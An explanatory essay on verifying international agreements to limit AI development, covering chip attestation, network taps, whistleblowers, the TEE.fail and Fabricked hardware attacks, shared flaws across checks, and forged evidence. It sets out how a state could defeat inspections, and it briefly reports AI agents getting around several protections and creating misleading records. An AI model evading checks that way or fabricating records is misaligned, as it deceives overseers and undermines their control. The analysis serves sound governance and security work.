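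Far more people could attempt a biological attack than could order a nuclear launch, and they would not need a crisis to begin. But they would need months to prepare, during which police or suspicious colleagues might notice them, whereas a president would have minutes to decide whether to launch.

The evidence for both dangers is incomplete. Corrupted data has put real nuclear forces on alert several times, but no hacker is known to have caused any of these alerts. Researchers have demonstrated a flaw in biological safeguards, though only on a computer, and no one is known to have used it to obtain anything dangerous. The researchers repaired the flaw before disclosing it publicly. Nuclear governments can also fix their computers in secret, but that doesn't remove a rival's fear that its own weapons have stopped working.

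## Checking compliance with an agreement on AI when computers may be compromised

Countries that consider advanced AI dangerous might agree to limit or slow its development. Each would want some assurance that the others were complying, because a country that slows down while a rival secretly continues loses its lead and faces the dangerous AI anyway. Most proposals for checking compliance, known as verification, rely partly on computers. The country under inspection might be able to compromise those computers, since it owns the data centres and may employ some of the world's best hackers.

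*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead. Keeping it would require strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is far below the security needed.

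### What inspectors would have to find out

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design for checking compliance that later proposals build on. Training the most advanced models takes a large number of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and a building full of them is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to write malicious software, with only the code and data differing, so finding the building is not enough. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected countries to tell those two uses apart.

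In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory as evidence of what it was training. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random and work with the developer to check whether the recorded run would have produced the saved weights. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

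Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If a forbidden run used a share v of a country's chips and inspectors examine s chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one chip that took part = 1 − (1 − v)^s

If the run used 1% of the country's chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country owns 100,000 chips or 10 million. But if the country can alter the chips' records, inspectors could examine every chip and find no evidence of the run.

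Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four claims that inspectors need to check:

1. The declared data centres did the work that the country says they did.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no hidden chip clusters large enough to break the rules.

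A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these violations inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 40% of hidden clusters, the country will build a hidden cluster and have a 60% chance of going undetected.

Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. This definition exempts the owners of smaller computers from inspection, but it leaves gaps. Shavit points out that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on much less equipment.

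The threshold also limits how long an agreement can work. For example, if the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model halved every year as chips and methods improved, a run that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in three years. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent such runs indefinitely. They see verification as a way to control the newest abilities long enough to prepare defences.

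### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record what they run and sign statements about it | A flaw in the chips, or a stolen signing key |
| Network taps | Devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Encrypted traffic, or a device that someone has altered |
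| Power meters and other physical sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' measured activity with what the declared work needs | Violations small enough to hide in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations privately, perhaps for a reward | A small and loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between people's answers | People who lie well |
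| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counter-intelligence |

The precision of the physical sensors matters a great deal. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for its power use only to within 5%, about 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work without being detected this way, which is enough for a large-scale violation as Baker and colleagues define it. Inspectors would also rerun random segments of the declared training to check whether they get roughly the same results, but a dishonest developer might be able to fake results that pass this test.

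The layers that rely on people need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing a violation in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 94%. With a team of ten, it would be under 10%. A government could lower the chance further by picking ten people it trusts and watching them closely. As AI agents take over more of the work of building AI, a secret project will need fewer people, and these layers will weaken.

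To find hidden clusters, inspectors would track chips from the factory to the scrapyard. They would also use satellite images, which a country could evade by building a data centre underwater. Baker and colleagues argue that few companies know how to do this, so the country would have to bring in outsiders who might reveal the project. The uncertainty about where Moonshot got the chips to train Kimi K3 suggests that tracking chips is difficult today.

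Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually have all six layers, but that a country could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, which is encouraging, but they had not built or attacked the systems, and their paper had not been peer reviewed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an earlier overview, recommends exercises in which experts play the cheating side and try to evade the checks.

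### Two sides that must trust the same device

Inspectors must be able to trust their readings, and the inspected country must be confident that inspection will not leak its secrets. It will be reluctant to let a rival attach a sensor to machines that hold its most valuable model weights, because the sensor could secretly transmit data and a dishonest inspector could also use it for sabotage.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. A device called an information barrier compares the measurement with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in the late 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes together.

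The owner of the warhead needs to know that the measuring device does not store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector needs to know that it will not show green for an empty container. Either side could rig a device that it built alone, so one solution is for both sides to build several identical copies together and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. Governments have tested such devices, but they do not seem to have used one to confirm warheads under a treaty.

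For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors would provide and secure. The inspected country would control the room and everything that leaves it. The country would load its models and training records onto the cluster, the inspectors' tests would run on them, and only a short result would come out. The country's guards would check people for storage devices as they left, and metal shielding might be needed to block radio signals.

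Limiting each result to yes or no protects large secrets much better than small ones, because each answer carries only one bit of information. If inspectors got 1,000 answers a day from tests designed to steal data, they would need more than 40 million years to extract a 2-terabyte model, but only 80 days to extract a few pages of text (about 10 kilobytes). The encryption discoveries that worried the NSA might be that short, so the country would also need to control what inspectors can test for.

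A trusted cluster is far more complicated than a warhead detector. A detector's information barrier is used for one fixed test of one object, so experts on both sides can examine every part of it. To check a training run, a trusted cluster must process terabytes of data from a system that changes every few months, and a cheater may have designed the data to mislead it. Human auditors could adapt their tests as they go, but they would see more secrets. Baker and colleagues cite a proposal by Harack and colleagues to physically isolate auditors who volunteer to work under those conditions.

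Both sides could more easily trust equipment whose design is public. But publishing a design also helps a country look for ways to cheat, so Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some checks and keeping others secret. The software in a simple sensor would also be a good candidate for a formal proof.

Some proposals go further and build enforcement into the chips, which would run only approved work. This would make hidden clusters much less useful, but it would also give hackers a new target. Anyone who gained control of the approval system could shut down a country's data centres or approve forbidden work. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to agree before anyone can block a country's chips.

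### Attacks on the chips' signed statements

The first layer depends on attestation, a chip's cryptographically signed statement of which software it is running. The signature is supposed to be impossible to forge because the signing key never leaves the chip. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the usual commercial purpose. A company renting a cloud provider's computers can run its work in a protected area the provider can't see into, and the attestation confirms that the right program ran there.

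In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this protection on recent server processors from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that an attacker can obtain the keys used for attestation. Someone with the keys can put a valid signature on a false statement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum review, reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents and that it passed at Intel's highest trust level. Nvidia's protection for AI chips depends on the same Intel and AMD processors, so the attack also makes Nvidia's attestations untrustworthy.

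The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000, and published estimates of the time required range from 3 to 15 minutes. An outsider would struggle to get into a guarded data centre, but its owner already has the necessary access and control.

The manufacturers did not dispute the research. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for the same reason. However, the companies sometimes act on attacks outside their promised protection. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different flaw that also requires physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

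This position is reasonable for ordinary customers, who mostly fear remote hackers and can rely on the cloud company's guards. An arms inspector cannot rely on the guards, because they work for the country under suspicion. Commercial attestation was designed for buildings whose owners have little incentive to take a server apart, but a government hiding a forbidden AI project would have a strong reason to do so.

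Inspectors could respond with cameras, seals and surprise visits, so that nobody could open a server without leaving a trace. That would make TEE.fail much harder to use, but it would not stop attacks that need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers presented one such attack, Fabricked, in 2026. It lets a dishonest operator of AMD servers read protected memory and forge attestations, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests.

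Three months before TEE.fail, Baker and colleagues thought the security features of current AI chips were unlikely to withstand attack by a determined state, partly because manufacturers put performance first. They also warned that flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the replacements might have flaws too. Separate sensors are cheaper to replace, and their designers can put security before speed.

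The published accounts of TEE.fail credit human researchers and do not mention AI, but there is some evidence that AI can help find related flaws. Google reviewed Intel's protected areas with help from its Gemini model and found five vulnerabilities, one of which allowed a complete compromise. In Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, a Google engineer credits AI tools such as Gemini with helping to find vulnerabilities, but it is unclear which ones or how much of the work people did.

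Intel also has access to Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* says the company will use the model to scan firmware, the basic software built into devices, and try it on some hardware. This could make future chips safer, but AI seems more likely to help with flaws in firmware and chip designs, which a model can read, than with attacks that require physical access to a server. A government that can force a chip maker to hand over its designs could also search them for flaws in the same way and keep the results to itself.

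### When separate checks share a flaw

Six layers sound reassuring, but their value depends on whether they fail separately. If three independent checks each miss 20% of violations, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Now add a 10% chance that all three share a flaw that the cheating country knows about and can use to defeat them all at once. The share of violations they miss becomes:

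0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0.8% ≈ 10.7%

The shared flaw accounts for nearly all the misses. The table shows what happens if the inspectors then make one improvement. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20% but has the same flaw | 10.1% |
| Halve the chance of the shared flaw to 5% | 5.8% |
| Add a check without the flaw that misses 50% | 5.4% |

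Adding a mediocre check of a different kind helps much more than adding another good check of the same kind. Whistleblowers, for example, may miss half of all violations, but a software flaw won't make them miss more. This is a strong reason to keep the human checks even if the technical ones become very good.

Shared flaws are easy to create by accident. The network taps, the power meters and the computers that analyse their data might all use the same cryptography library. A flaw in that library, like the one Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates, could then affect every reading. Inspectors might also use one AI model to review all the evidence, so anything that fooled the model would get past every check. In OpenAI's test system, agents similarly used one internal service to get around several separate protections.

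AI could raise or lower the 10%. A country that wants to cheat could use AI to search all the inspection equipment for a shared flaw with little effort, and it would have months to do so. The inspectors could run the same search before installing anything. This would probably help them more if the equipment is simple and they can still change it, and less if they rely on complicated chips already in millions of machines.

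### Forged evidence and false accusations

Compromised computers can also ruin an agreement that everyone is keeping. Someone who can forge an attestation to hide a forbidden training run can also forge one that reports a run that never happened. The forger might be a third country that wants the agreement to fail, or a member looking for an excuse to leave. The accused country would have trouble proving its innocence, because its best evidence would come from the machines the forger had compromised.

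AI systems might create misleading records without being told to, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors who found such records in a national data centre could easily mistake them for a government's attempt to cheat.

The possibility of forgery also helps countries that really do cheat. After TEE.fail, if inspectors found a genuine attestation of a forbidden run, the country responsible could plausibly claim that someone had forged it with a stolen key.

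Doubt about the inspection equipment may end an agreement even if nobody has tampered with the equipment. Suppose a country would be 100 units worse off if its rival cheated, and 20 units worse off if it left the agreement to race openly. It should stay only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below 20%. Before any inspection, it puts that chance at 30%. If the equipment works, an inspection catches 80% of cheating and gives no false alarms. The inspection finds nothing, but the country suspects that someone may have rigged the equipment to always report compliance.

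| Suspected chance that someone has rigged the equipment | Cheating the inspection would miss | Remaining chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 7.9% |
| 25% | 40% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 20.5% |

In the last case the country leaves the agreement, although its rival may have complied and the equipment may have worked. News of an attack such as TEE.fail could move a government from the first row towards the last overnight. Governments do not decide by such a simple formula, and a country that greatly feared an open race would tolerate more doubt. But the example shows why inspectors need equipment that works and that both sides trust.

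Ordinary errors would also cause accusations. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and each check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, they could expect two or three false reports a year. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand closer checks or a temporary pause at that data centre. These steps make it less likely that one forged file destroys the agreement, but a real cheat could use the delay to finish a training run.

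The steps matter because the final responses could be severe. For a serious violation, Baker and colleagues list options that include sanctions and cyber or physical attacks. A false accusation could therefore set off the kind of sabotage that some strategists have proposed as a deterrent.

National intelligence could help a government check an accusation against evidence from outside the inspection system. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its sources, in which case other countries have to take its word. If the agency gathers the evidence by hacking, the other side may mistake the intrusion for preparation for an attack. Acton describes the same danger for nuclear networks.

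### Checks that need little trusted software

Inspectors can check a good deal without trusting the other side's computers. Shavit notes that Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random under the START treaties, in return for knowing that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The MIRI report accepts that many of the ideal technical checks for AI are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them.

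How well physical inspection works depends on what the agreement forbids. If it requires a country to shut down certain clusters, inspectors can confirm that the power is off and seal the doors. If it limits the number of chips at a site, inspectors can count the chips. They would need some trusted equipment to detect tampering between visits, but it could be very simple. However, if the agreement allows large training runs and forbids only certain training data or model abilities, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing, which they cannot learn by looking at the chips or measuring their power use.

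A blunt rule is therefore easier to check than a precise one, but it also requires the country to give up harmless and useful work. Choosing between the two is probably the most important decision in designing an agreement while attestation is unreliable. Governments in a hurry might begin with a temporary halt at the largest sites and allow more kinds of work as better tools became available. They would have to want the agreement badly to give up that work, and the MIRI report assumes from the start that they do.

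Physical inspection is also limited to sites the inspectors know about, so it does little against hidden clusters. Frequent visits give inspectors more chances to spy. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by having the host's representatives accompany them everywhere, and AI inspectors could do the same.

AI could help the inspectors too. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI auditors, which could devise new tests based on what they found. Unlike a human auditor, an AI auditor could have its memory wiped afterwards so that it carried no secrets away. But both countries would have to trust the model, and each might suspect the other of having trained it to overlook something. METR had to leave much of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one of the models under investigation, and inspectors short of staff and time could end up in a similar position.

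An agreement that relied mainly on data reported by today's chips would not hold up well against better hacking. One that combined seals, power meters, interviews and spying might hold up fairly well, because even a cheater with good AI tools would have to defeat several different kinds of check for months and keep everyone involved quiet.

### Research and talks so far

Little money has gone into building these tools. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of devices that would monitor or restrict chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more announced in 2025 for related hardware. They said most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work, and called for more funding, pilot projects and serious attempts to break the resulting systems. New devices would then take time to manufacture and install, possibly by the million,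 so a government that wants them in a crisis has to start years earlier.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything that would require tools for checking compliance. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular discussions and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not mention inspections or limits on development.

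Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach.

An incident channel would still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, the US government could say so before China concluded that it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably also need technical staff for the job.

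The channel requires much less verification than a limit on AI, because neither country has to open its data centres. But the government receiving a warning still has to decide whether to believe it, and a state could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Logs that the other side could check would make the sender's account more convincing, though they might reveal how its models or networks work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two governments protect sensitive information.
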